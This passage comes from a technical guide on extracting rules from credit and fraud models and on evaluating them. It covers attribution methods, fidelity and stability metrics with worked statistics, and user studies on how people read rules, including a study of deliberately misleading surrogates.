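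5. Rank the remaining rules by the size of their coefficients.

For the example scorer, the feature weights are 0.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x2. A rule that uses only x2 therefore has a penalty 1.5 times as large as a rule that uses only x1, and must improve the fit more to be kept.

Sovrano tested RuleSHAP on five language models with planted rules. One rule was to write several paragraphs whenever a topic was uncommon and fairly positive. The extraction methods were given only numerical scores for the topics and the models' answers, and had to recover 14 pairs of a planted condition and the answer property it affected. RuleSHAP ranked exactly the right rule first in 57% of cases on average, compared with 31% for RuleFit and 0% for a decision tree. Most of the gain came from step 3. RuleSHAP's figure fell to 18% without the weighted choice of features, but only to 47% without the adjusted penalty.

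RuleSHAP and RuleFit were almost equally good at picking out the cases that a planted rule affected. The median agreement for the top-ranked rule was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, where 1 is perfect agreement. RuleSHAP was better at stating the right conditions, which is closer to internal fidelity than to fidelity. But it left between 943 and 2,316 rules per language model, so a reader would have to rely on the ranking and look only at the first few.

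These results may not carry over to credit, because the planted rules had thresholds that a tree can reproduce exactly. A scorer with a slanted boundary has no exact threshold rule to recover. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) also uses the name RuleSHAP, but for a different method, a Bayesian regression for health data.

### Checks that randomise the model

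An attribution that describes a model should change if the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests of this for saliency maps, which are pictures of the attributions of an image's pixels. The first test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise its training images.

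Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by size of attribution stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and when Adebayo and colleagues included them in the ranking, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately.

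The signs of the gradients matter more in credit decisions than in images because they show which features hurt an applicant and which helped her. A lender that runs this test should therefore keep the signs.

Later work found problems with the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On this task, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. Whether guided backpropagation passes thus depends on the task, while methods that use unmodified gradients have more support.

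In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues object to using the tests to rank methods. The first test rewards maps that differ before and after randomisation, but two maps of pure noise differ as much as any other pair. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower layers intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions each method rated as important and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat both plain and integrated gradients on this measure.

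A firm can still use randomisation as a minimum test of its attributions. If a lender randomises all of its network's weights and the attributions stay the same, it should not send them to applicants. A change shows only that the attributions depend on the model in some way.

### Why attributions do not show what would change a decision

An applicant may read a positive attribution for income as a sign that more income would help. This can be wrong even if the attribution is correct. Suppose a score depends on one feature, which is zero at the baseline and 0.4 for the applicant. In one model, the score rises steadily from 0 to 0.24 between those values. In another, it rises from 0 to 0.30 when the feature reaches 0.3, then falls to 0.24 at 0.4. The attribution is 0.24 in both models by completeness, but increasing the feature further raises the score in the first and lowers it in the second.

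*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. If the model could be any function in a sufficiently rich class, such as those a moderately sized neural network can represent, an analyst who sees only the attributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the output responds to a small change in a feature.

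The theorem concerns guarantees across all models in the class, so attributions might still work well for the networks that firms train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

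Integrated gradients generally did worse here with the average of the data as the baseline than with the minimum of each feature, although both were often near chance. So although the average fits Regulation B, it may be a poor baseline for advising an applicant on what to change.

These methods describe the example scorer correctly because it is a weighted sum. Dividing the refused applicant's shortfall by the score's gradient with respect to either feature gives the increase she needs in that feature. With a neural network, the gradient may change as the feature increases, so the lender has to rerun the model with the changed input to check whether the increase is enough.

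Bilodeau and colleagues generally recommend this kind of repeated querying. They calculate that, provided the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 model runs are enough to test whether a model responds to a 5% change in any of ten features. The test would detect over 90% of real effects and raise no false alarms. A lender that follows the Court of Justice's suggestion to tell applicants what would have led to a different result should therefore find this out by querying the model. Attributions are better suited to Regulation B, where the question is how an applicant compares with an average.

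### Disagreement between methods

Two analysts can use the same model, applicant and baseline and still get different attributions if they choose different paths from the baseline to the case, as in the example with the smaller of two inputs. Integrated gradients uses a straight line, while *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a different path. Any such path gives attributions with the correct sum.

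Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are unique. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, list sets of conditions under which integrated gradients are the only possible method. A firm can cite this result in its documentation, but it still has to argue that the conditions suit its purpose.

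Correlated features cause another kind of disagreement, between models trained on the same data. Suppose one training run produces a network that relies on income and the next produces an equally accurate one that relies on savings. A ranking method must then change the order of the two features between runs, be wrong about one of the networks, or leave the features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked formal proof that this holds for every ranking method, assuming only that equally good models can rely on different features.

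For gradient-boosted trees, a common type of ensemble, *The Attribution Impossibility* derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two features with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, one feature would get about five times as much attribution as the other, although the formula needed a correction factor to fit the experiments. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many separately trained models, which makes them more stable but gives up the ranking within a correlated group. A lender would also have difficulty using the average to explain a refusal, because it describes a collection of models, only one of which was used to refuse the applicant.

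Grouping correlated features avoids this because it needs only the deployed model. Sovrano follows the SHAP documentation and credits each group as a whole. A lender could use group attributions in its technical file, but "income and savings" might be too vague for a US refusal notice if only one of the two lowered the score.

### Uses in practice, and the access they need

Attributions are most useful for checking a rule. If a surrogate tree gives low savings as the reason for a refusal, but savings have an attribution near zero, a reviewer can alter the applicant's savings, rerun the model and see whether the score changes.

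Attributions can also reveal a feature that a surrogate left out. The rule "approve if x1 exceeds 0.5" rejects the applicant at (0.4, 0.8), whom the scorer approves. Relative to the average applicant, her attributions are −0.06 for x1 and +0.12 for x2, so the larger one is for x2, which the rule does not use. With a real model, an analyst would compute attributions for every case where the rules and the model disagree, then look for features that repeatedly have large attributions. This will not find every problem. In Bastani and colleagues' diabetes forest, none of the features behind the faulty pattern was among the 40 most influential.

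Gradient methods have had their clearest successes in debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a given target, such as a protein. They noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions despite having different neighbours. A flaw in the network's design had prevented it from combining information about atoms and bonds properly. The developers could find the flaw without trusting the exact attribution values, because they used the pattern only to decide where to look.

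Integrated gradients can be computed without retraining, but they require the network itself or an interface that returns gradients. SHAP and LIME need only a query interface, preferably one that returns the score and not just the decision. If the interface returns a neural network's scores, an analyst can also approximate its gradients by changing one input at a time. With 20 features and 50 points on the line, this takes 50 × 21 = 1,050 queries per applicant, and it fails if the vendor rounds the scores so coarsely that small changes disappear.

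## Measuring fidelity and stability

An analyst's fidelity figure depends on which cases they test and how they count agreement. The same tree can match a model's decisions for 96% of all applicants but only 75% of those near the approval threshold. The tests in this section work for any extracted rules, whether they came from a surrogate tree, named concepts or attributions.

### The test protocol

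The analyst divides the cases into three parts, extracts the rules from one, uses another to choose settings such as tree size, and keeps the third for a single final test. Trying twenty tree sizes and reporting the best result on the same cases would overstate fidelity. If possible, the test cases should be more recent than the others, because the firm will use the rules to explain future decisions.

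For a model f, rules g and n test cases,

fidelity = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / n.

The analyst then repeats the calculation for parts of the test set. Published comparisons usually give one average per dataset, so a firm has to calculate the breakdown itself. The example scorer shows how much the results can differ. The two-leaf tree is the rule "approve if x1 exceeds 0.5", and the eight-leaf tree uses four bands of x2.

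| Test cases | Two-leaf tree | Eight-leaf tree |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 83.3% | 95.8% |
| Applicants the scorer approves | 83.3% | 95.8% |
| Applicants with x2 above 0.8 | 73.3% | 96.5% |
| Applicants with scores from 0.45 to 0.55 | 56.3% | 75.0% |

The second row measures agreement separately for each class the model outputs. Here it equals the average because the scorer approves half of all applicants and the errors are symmetrical, which is rare in practice.

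The third row shows agreement by group. Among applicants with x2 above 0.8, every disagreement is a case where the two-leaf tree refuses someone the scorer approves. If older applicants tended to have high x2 values, a reviewer who relied on the tree would conclude that the scorer treats them more harshly than it does. A firm should run this test for every group that discrimination law protects, even if the model doesn't use group membership as an input.

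The last row covers applicants near the decision threshold of 0.5. All the eight-leaf tree's disagreements with the scorer fall in this band. Only a sixth of applicants are in it, so the overall average looks good, but these are the people for whom a small change in circumstances would reverse the decision. If a vendor's interface returns decisions without scores, the analyst can find such cases by altering inputs slightly and seeing which decisions change.

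Testing rules on the model's errors requires the true outcomes. In Lal and Mithal's experiments, a surrogate tree matched a network on only 38.5% of its errors on the car data. Their shortened rule lists had the same weakness on two of the four datasets. Fidelity fell from 98.5% on all test cases to 53.1% on the network's errors on the nursery data, and from 94.5% to 53.8% on the car data. They explain that a network's errors often come from patterns that are rare or misleading in the training data, which they had also used to decide which rules to keep. A lender can test its rules on wrong approvals but usually not on wrong refusals, because it doesn't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

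Unusual inputs need a separate test because a rule set, unlike a tree, may have no rule for a case or several conflicting ones. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) selects rules so that every training case matches exactly one, but new cases may not. If several rules apply, it uses the one that covers the most training cases, and if none applies, it predicts the most common class. This default may agree with the model by chance, but it gives an applicant no reason for the decision. The analyst should therefore count cases that no rule covers separately and report them as unexplained.

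In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) measure each rule separately. A rule's coverage is the share of all cases that meet its conditions, and its fidelity is how often it agrees with the model on those cases. Both figures are necessary. If a rule set covers 80% of applicants and matches the model for 95% of them, only 76% of all applicants get a rule that agrees with the model's decision.

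### Why raw agreement misleads

If a model nearly always gives the same output, rules can agree with it almost perfectly and explain nothing. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a European bank's fraud detection system, a tree ensemble that scores about 4.2 million card transactions a day. About 0.08% of them, or 3,360, are fraudulent. The system flags 83% of these (its recall), or about 2,790. Of all the transactions it flags, 71% are fraudulent (its precision), so it flags about 3,900 in total.

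A rule that never flags anything disagrees with the system only on the 3,900 transactions the system blocked. The rule therefore has a fidelity of 99.9% but explains none of the blocked payments.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the rules and the model gave their outputs independently, each at its usual rate. If the model flags a fraction a of cases and the rules flag a fraction b, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no higher than chance.

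For the rule that never flags anything, b is 0, so pₑ equals pₒ and kappa is 0. Another rule might flag 3,900 transactions, half of which the model also flags. This rule misses 1,950 of the model's flags and adds 1,950 of its own, so it also disagrees with the model 3,900 times. Its raw fidelity is again 99.9%, but its kappa is 0.50.

The same kappa can correspond to different levels of raw agreement. If the model and the rules each approve half of all applicants, a kappa of 0.8 requires 90% agreement. If each approves 90%, it requires 96.4%. The analyst should therefore also report agreement by class in both directions. For the fraud system, this means the percentage of the model's flags that the rules reproduce and the percentage of the rules' flags that the model reproduces. Both are 50% for the second rule, so that rule would give no reason to half of the customers whose payments the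 system blocks.

Mestre and colleagues compare explanation techniques for this bank and rate rule extraction 4 out of 5 for fidelity. The rating draws on a synthesis of the literature, so the bank would still have to measure how well its own extracted rules agree with its system.

### Sampling error

A fidelity figure from a sample of cases is an estimate. For a fidelity of p on n independent cases, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

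1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 94% fidelity measured on 1,000 cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.5 percentage points. For the same fidelity in a group of 50 applicants, it is 6.6 points, and the normal-approximation formula starts to fail, giving an upper limit above 100%. Wilson's interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 84% to 98%. A lender with such a result can't say whether its rules match the model's decisions as often for this group as for everyone else.

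Small samples also make tests on a model's errors imprecise. Lal and Mithal's percentages for the car data are consistent with a total of 13 errors, of which the tree matched five. If so, the tree's true fidelity on such cases could be anywhere from about 18% to 64%. That range is too wide to show how often the tree fails to match the model's errors, but the result is a good reason to run the test on larger samples.

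A test that finds no disagreements supports a fidelity claim only if it includes enough cases. If the true fidelity were 95%, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. An analyst therefore needs 59 cases without a disagreement to claim at least 95% fidelity with 95% confidence. If there is one disagreement, the number rises to 93. A claim of at least 99% fidelity requires 299 cases without a disagreement.

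A random sample can also contain too few of the cases that matter. Among 1,000 random transactions, the fraud system would flag about one. The bank should test its rules on all the flagged transactions in its logs and on a random sample of the rest, then weight the two results by each group's share of all transactions to get the overall figure. The formulas also assume that cases are independent. The analyst may learn little more from twenty payments on one stolen card than from one, so sampling cards is safer than sampling payments.

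### Internal fidelity and feature rankings

All the measures so far compare outputs, so they can't test internal fidelity, which is whether the rules and the model rely on the same features. Someone could even build a surrogate to hide a feature that the model uses.

One test ranks the features by their importance in the rules and in the model, then compares the rankings. Hemker and colleagues use rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list:

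RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A(d).

A(d) is the proportion of features that the two lists share among their first d entries, and p, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. If two long lists are identical except that income and savings are swapped in the first two places, the overlap is exactly p. It would be 0.9 with p at 0.9 but 0.5 with p at 0.5, so the overlap means little unless the analyst also reports p.

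Bonasera and Carrizosa tested several measures at once on random forests of 500 small trees, trained on 14 datasets. They used four methods to extract at most four rules from each forest. One method, SIRUS, limits the forest's thresholds to a few values per feature and keeps the rules that recur most often. The feature match in the table is an F1 score comparing the features in the rules with the forest's most important 5% of features. The last column gives the proportion of trees that share at least one condition with the rules.

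| Method | Disagreement with the forest | Feature match | Trees represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 5.4% | 0.571 | 6.4% |
| RuleFit | 9.7% | 0.259 | 17.8% |
| Bonasera and Carrizosa's method | 10.7% | 0.546 | 35.5% |
| NodeHarvest | 17.9% | 0.152 | 11.2% |

SIRUS agreed with the forest most often and used the right features, but its rules represented the fewest trees. Bonasera and Carrizosa attribute this to its very short rules. Their measure of how well rules represent the trees also counts only exact matches, so it treats "x1 > 0.50" and "x1 > 0.51" as different conditions. It favours their own method, which selects rules partly for the conditions they share with the rest of the forest. The feature match is more useful to a lender. RuleFit and Bonasera and Carrizosa's method disagreed with the forest almost equally often, but RuleFit's feature match was less than half as high.

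Feature rankings show which features matter but not in which direction or at what values, so rules that reward high debt could have the same ranking as a model that penalises it.

### Testing the rules by intervention

A stronger test of internal fidelity is to make a change and check whether the rules predict the model's response. With a query interface, the analyst can change one input at a time and rerun the model. The changes should be realistic, because the model's response to an impossible applicant is little evidence of its normal behaviour.

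In the example scorer, raising x1 by 0.1 turns a refusal into an approval for 10% of all applicants. The two-leaf tree, with a fidelity of 83.3%, also predicts a change for 10%, but it identifies only 15% of the applicants whose decision really changes. The eight-leaf tree, with a fidelity of 95.8%, identifies 58% of them. If a lender used either tree to tell refused applicants what would lead to approval, ordinary fidelity would greatly overstate how often the advice was right.

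An analyst with access to a network's internals can also disable or replace the part that the rules describe. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Biloš, Wilson and colleagues at Morgan Stanley combined such interventions with output measures. Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. The researchers studied three of them on 49 classification datasets and ten with numerical outputs.

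The surrogates are simple procedures rather than if-then rules. For the models TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the surrogate is a vote among the labeled rows, with each row's label weighted by the attention (a measure of influence) that the network gives the row in one late layer. For TabICLv2, the surrogate averages the network's internal representations of the rows with the same label, then picks the label whose average is closest to the new row's representation.

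A surrogate counts as faithful if it meets four criteria:

1. Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. Its predicted labels agree with the model's with a kappa of at least 0.8.
4. It still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the components it names.

| Model and task | Probabilities | Accuracy | Kappa | Intervention |
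|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, fewer than ten classes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| TabPFNv2, ten classes | Fail | Borderline | Borderline | Pass |
| TabPFNv2, numerical output | Pass | Pass | Not applicable | Pass |
| TabICL (all versions), classes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| TabICLv2, numerical output | Fail | Fail | Not applicable | Pass |
| Mitra, classes | Pass | Borderline | Pass | Pass |

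Biloš and colleagues report that, on the first two criteria alone, the surrogate passed on 40 of the 49 classification datasets for TabPFNv2 and on 43 for TabICLv2. The verdict on TabPFNv2 also depends on separating out the ten-class datasets. Averaged over all 49 datasets, its surrogate was 5.0 points less accurate than the model, which is outside the limit and slightly worse than the 4.5 points that made Mitra borderline.

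The evidence for the fourth criterion is weaker than the criterion's wording suggests. In their main intervention on TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues removed the named component instead of preserving it. When they made the attention in that layer uniform, the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common class. This shows that the model needs the component, but other parts of the network may also contribute, as the researchers acknowledge for tasks with many classes.

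They then used the surrogates to predict what would damage each model. Flipping the labels of the most central rows should harm a weighted vote, and replacing every value with its rank in the column should harm a method based on distances. Both changes hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than they hurt an ordinary small network retrained on the same altered data. The comparison with the ordinary network is essential because some other changes that caused large drops hurt it at least as much. Flipping labels lowered TabPFNv2's performance by 3.7 points and TabICLv2's by 3.3, while ranking lowered them by 8.0 and 10.1. These losses are similar for the two models, so the test provides little evidence that one votes while the other compares averages.

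In the same study, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 gave the same label in 93.4% of cases, although they appear to work differently, while TabPFNv2's own surrogate matched it in only 87.4%. Judged by output agreement alone, TabICLv2 would be the better explanation of TabPFNv2. TabICLv2's surrogate matched its model's labels in 92.2% of cases and passed the test on probabilities, but the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right was 0.46, compared with 0.04 for the model. Correlation does not detect this problem because it ignores scale. A lender that sets interest rates from a model's score should therefore also measure how far the surrogate's scores differ from the model's.

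### Repeating the extraction

To test stability, the analyst extracts the rules several times and compares the results. It matters what changes between runs:

- A new random seed, with the same model and cases, shows how much the rules depend on chance in the algorithm.
- A new sample of cases, with the same model, shows whether another analyst with different records would find the same rules.
- A retrained model shows how much of the explanation the firm would have to replace after an update.

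Before any of these, the analyst should check that the model gives repeatable outputs. In Biloš and colleagues' tests, reordering a table's columns changed the accuracy of the unmodified models by up to 8 points on some datasets. Rules extracted with one column order might be less faithful with another, so the extraction record should include the order used.

Hemker and colleagues ran the first kind of test and found that CGXplain returned the same rules, whereas ECLAIRE returned different ones. They also repeated the experiment on five divisions of the data, training a new network each time. On the home-equity credit data, CGXplain's fidelity averaged 92.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The number of rules varied much more, averaging 5.1 with a standard deviation of 1.3, so stable fidelity does not guarantee stable rules. Because the data and the network changed together,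 nobody can tell from these figures which caused the variation.

For the second kind of test, the best evidence is still Bastani and colleagues' diabetes forest, where about a third of the splits varied with the sample. A lender with similar results could not treat the exact thresholds in its tree as facts about the model.

The analyst can compare two rule sets with the Dice index, which is twice the number of shared conditions divided by the total number of conditions in both. If one extraction gives "x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.3" and another gives only "x1 > 0.5", the index is (2 × 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Like Bonasera and Carrizosa's measure, the index treats thresholds of 0.50 and 0.51 as completely different, so the analyst should first round thresholds to steps too small to matter in practice. Comparing only the outputs, by contrast, can miss a complete change of rules.

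For a lender, the most relevant measure is the share of refused applicants who would get the same principal reasons from both extractions. If it is 80%, one refused applicant in five would get different reasons depending on which extraction the lender used.

High stability is of little use without fidelity. In the fraud example, the Dice index would be 1 if every extraction returned the rule that never flags anything.

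### What a fidelity figure must state

"Fidelity: 94%" could describe a careful surrogate, or a rule that approves everyone when the model approves 94% of applicants. For a reviewer to use the figure, the firm has to state:

- the model version, and whether the test compared decisions or scores;
- where the test cases came from, their dates and number, and whether the analyst kept them out of both extraction and the choice of settings;
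- the share of cases with each output, kappa, and agreement by class;
- the margin of error, and the number of cases that no rule covers;
- the results for protected groups, for cases near the threshold, for the model's known errors and for unusual inputs, with the number of cases in each;
- how well the rules predicted the effect of changed inputs;
- how many times the analyst repeated the extraction, what changed between runs, and how much the rules and reasons varied.

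A lender might write: "We tested the rules on 2,000 applications from January to March 2026, none of which had been used to extract or select them. The rules gave the same decision as version 3 of the model in 94% of cases (95% interval: 93% to 95%). The rules and the model each approved 60% of applicants, and kappa was 0.88. Among the 300 applicants nearest the threshold, agreement was 78%, plus or minus 5 points. When we extracted the rules ten times with new samples, 81% of refused applicants received the same principal reason every time." A supervisor could see from this that the rules describe the model reasonably well overall, but that the lender must check them against the model before sending reasons to borderline applicants.

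## Testing whether people can read and use the rules

Most papers on rule extraction measure readability by counting rules and conditions, as Kopanja and colleagues did for CORTEX, or by counting a tree's leaves and levels. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) lists other proxies, such as how many different features the rules mention and how much the rules overlap. As of 2021, no complete study had tested how these proxies affect readers.

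Counts are quick to compute and easy to reproduce, so they are useful for comparing two versions of the same tree. But they are a poor measure of whether a loan officer can use the tree in her job. She may have to predict the model's output for a case, spot a wrong decision, tell an applicant what would change the result, or help him contest it by finding the wrong entry in his file.

These tasks can differ in difficulty even when the rules, and therefore the rule count, stay the same. To predict that the example scorer's eight-leaf tree will refuse the applicant at (0.4, 0.6), a reader finds her band of x2, from 0.5 to 0.75, and checks that 0.4 is below that band's threshold of 0.417. To find every change that would get her approved, the reader also has to look at the next band, where the threshold is only 0.25, and realise that the tree would approve her if x2 rose above 0.75.

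### Which rules slow readers down

Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, gave inexperienced participants several tasks with explanations of seven sizes. Participants generally took longer as complexity increased. According to a summary by Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, participants in this credit-scoring setting preferred decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid, and were more accurate with them than with the other formats. But *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an older experiment by Subramanian and colleagues in which trees worked better than tables for people following investment strategies. A lender therefore can't assume that either format will suit its own staff.

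The order of the rules also matters. In a list joined by "else if", a rule applies only if every rule above it has failed, so the reader has to check those first. *Visualizing Rule Sets* cites a comparison in which people interpreted independent if-then rules faster and more accurately than such lists. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a survey in which 70 undergraduates used rules about credit-card data to make predictions. They took less than half as long with a method whose conditions can list several allowed values as with two older methods. The paper suggests rule order as an explanation, but the faster method's models were also designed to be small, so the format may not explain the whole difference in time.

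Lage and colleagues tested the effects of different kinds of complexity separately. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, after excluding those who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long over one answer. To prevent prior knowledge from helping participants, they wrote rules by hand about which medicines or meals suit invented aliens. Participants predicted a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation followed the rules, or judged whether changing one fact would change the result of that check. The table shows the estimated extra time participants needed to answer correctly.

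| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Concepts defined separately instead of inside the rules | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

A concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. Only the two effects involving concepts were statistically significant in both settings. The experiment probably exaggerates the burden of concepts somewhat, because every question on concepts required readers to use all of them, while readers of a longer rule set could skip lines that did not apply.

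None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Accuracy did vary with the type of question. In the experiment on length, the odds of answering correctly when a fact was changed were about a quarter of the odds for a simple prediction with the medicines, and under a fifth with the meals. Refused applicants face much the same task when they want to know what would change the decision. A test that only asks people to predict outputs would therefore overstate how well they can use the rules to work this out.

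These results suggest that rules over named concepts may be harder to use when the names are unfamiliar. A loan officer has to learn what an analyst means by "unstable income", for example, whereas a dermatologist already knows what an irregular border is. Lage and colleagues also cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people apply logic programs faster.

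Neither experiment compared concepts with attributions, so they do not show which readers would use better. A fair comparison would give two groups the same cases and report each task separately. Attributions might help a dermatologist decide which part of a photograph to re-examine but not predict the next referral, because they contain no conditions. Concept rules might help her predict the referral, but she might trust a wrong "irregular border" label and not look at the photograph.

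### Catching the model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that was a weighted sum of two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions, which were almost always the same for everyone.

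People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights, even though following it would have improved their estimates. The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In three of the four experiments, participants who could see that weight corrected the price less than those who could not.

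Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the weights overloaded them with information. That fits the first two experiments, in which people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output. Loan officers reading rules might behave differently from the public reading a weighted sum. Still, a display that helps people predict a model can make them worse at correcting it, so a team has to test both prediction and correction.

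### Confidence without accuracy

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied 37 analysts, some of them professional fraud reviewers, who completed 3,735 case reviews on five datasets. The analysts saw the model's score, either alone or with written reasons and a bar chart of Shapley attributions. The researchers compared eight versions of the attributions, which differed in what replaced a feature when the method switched it off.

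No version reliably improved accuracy compared with showing no explanation. A moderate gain remains possible, because the reported error for the version with the highest estimate implies that the odds of a correct decision could be between 0.8 and 1.7 times those without an explanation. Three versions raised confidence, with the odds of a higher rating about 1.5 to 1.6 times those without an explanation. A bank that measured only its analysts' confidence in their decisions would therefore have judged the explanations a success.

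Technical measures were no better at predicting which explanations analysts found clear. Analysts rated the version with a baseline of zero the least clear of the eight, even though it did best on a common faithfulness test, which removes the features with the largest attributions and measures how quickly the model's predictions become uncertain. Analysts also tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

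Lage and colleagues cite a similar finding from medicine by Bussone and colleagues (2015). Overly detailed explanations from clinical decision aids increased trust but also led to over-reliance, while short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but lowered trust. An auditor's situation is different because she can query the model and rerun the extraction, whereas a fraud analyst has a queue of cases to clear.

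### A readable explanation of an untrustworthy model

Misplaced trust is most harmful when the rules hide something that would make people reject the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built such a case. Their model predicted which defendants were too risky to release on bail, and it used race and gender. The model was itself a readable rule set, so they could show it to people and find out whether those people would trust it. They then produced three other rule sets that imitated the model, and controlled which features each could mention.

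The participants were 41 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions. Each saw either the model or one of the imitations and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. "Record" in the table means earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students had named as the most relevant features.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
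|---|---|---|
| The model itself, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with record only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too large to be chance. The students' written reasons show that they mainly looked for race and gender in the rules. They read the rules correctly and drew a sensible conclusion, but the rules misrepresented what the model based its decisions on. Fidelity stayed high because other features carried enough of the same information.

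A firm should test internal fidelity before readability, because if the rules give false reasons, making the rules clearer will only make those reasons more convincing.

### Whether warnings, task design or training help

Someone who favours explanations could argue that these failures come from how people received them, which a firm can fix. The evidence on warnings depends on how specific they are. Lakkaraju and Bastani told all participants that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes, and 88% of those who saw the most misleading rules trusted the model anyway. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues instead displayed a message that a particular apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They then found no significant difference in how far people corrected the model with and without its weights in view. A lender that copied this would first need to detect unusual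 applications, and the researchers suggest training a second model to do so.

Asking people for their own estimates before showing them the model may also help. In the one experiment where visible weights did not make errors harder to correct, participants had estimated every price before they saw the model. That experiment also differed in other ways, including a shorter training phase, so the order may not fully explain the result.

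Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore the model with an interactive tool, which could show its rules separately for each race or gender. Only one trusted the model. With so few people, the true share who would trust it could be as high as 64%. The method also works only if someone thinks to ask about race.

Training has the weakest support. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, the analysts became faster but no more accurate as they reviewed more cases, and the professionals were about as accurate as the others. A course on how explanations fail might help more than experience with cases did.

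### A small reader test

Stan and colleagues recommend user studies, or protocols designed for auditors, when explanations serve high-stakes decisions. A team can run a modest version before release. The participants should be the people who will receive the explanation, so the team should test a refusal notice on applicants, not staff.

| Task | What the reader receives | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
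| Predict | The rules and ten new cases | The output for each case |
| Spot errors | Ten cases with the model's decisions, some known to be wrong | Which decisions to override |
| Change the result | Ten refused applicants, each with a proposed change | Whether the change would lead to approval |
| Contest | A file with one false entry that affected the decision | The entry, and the condition it affects |

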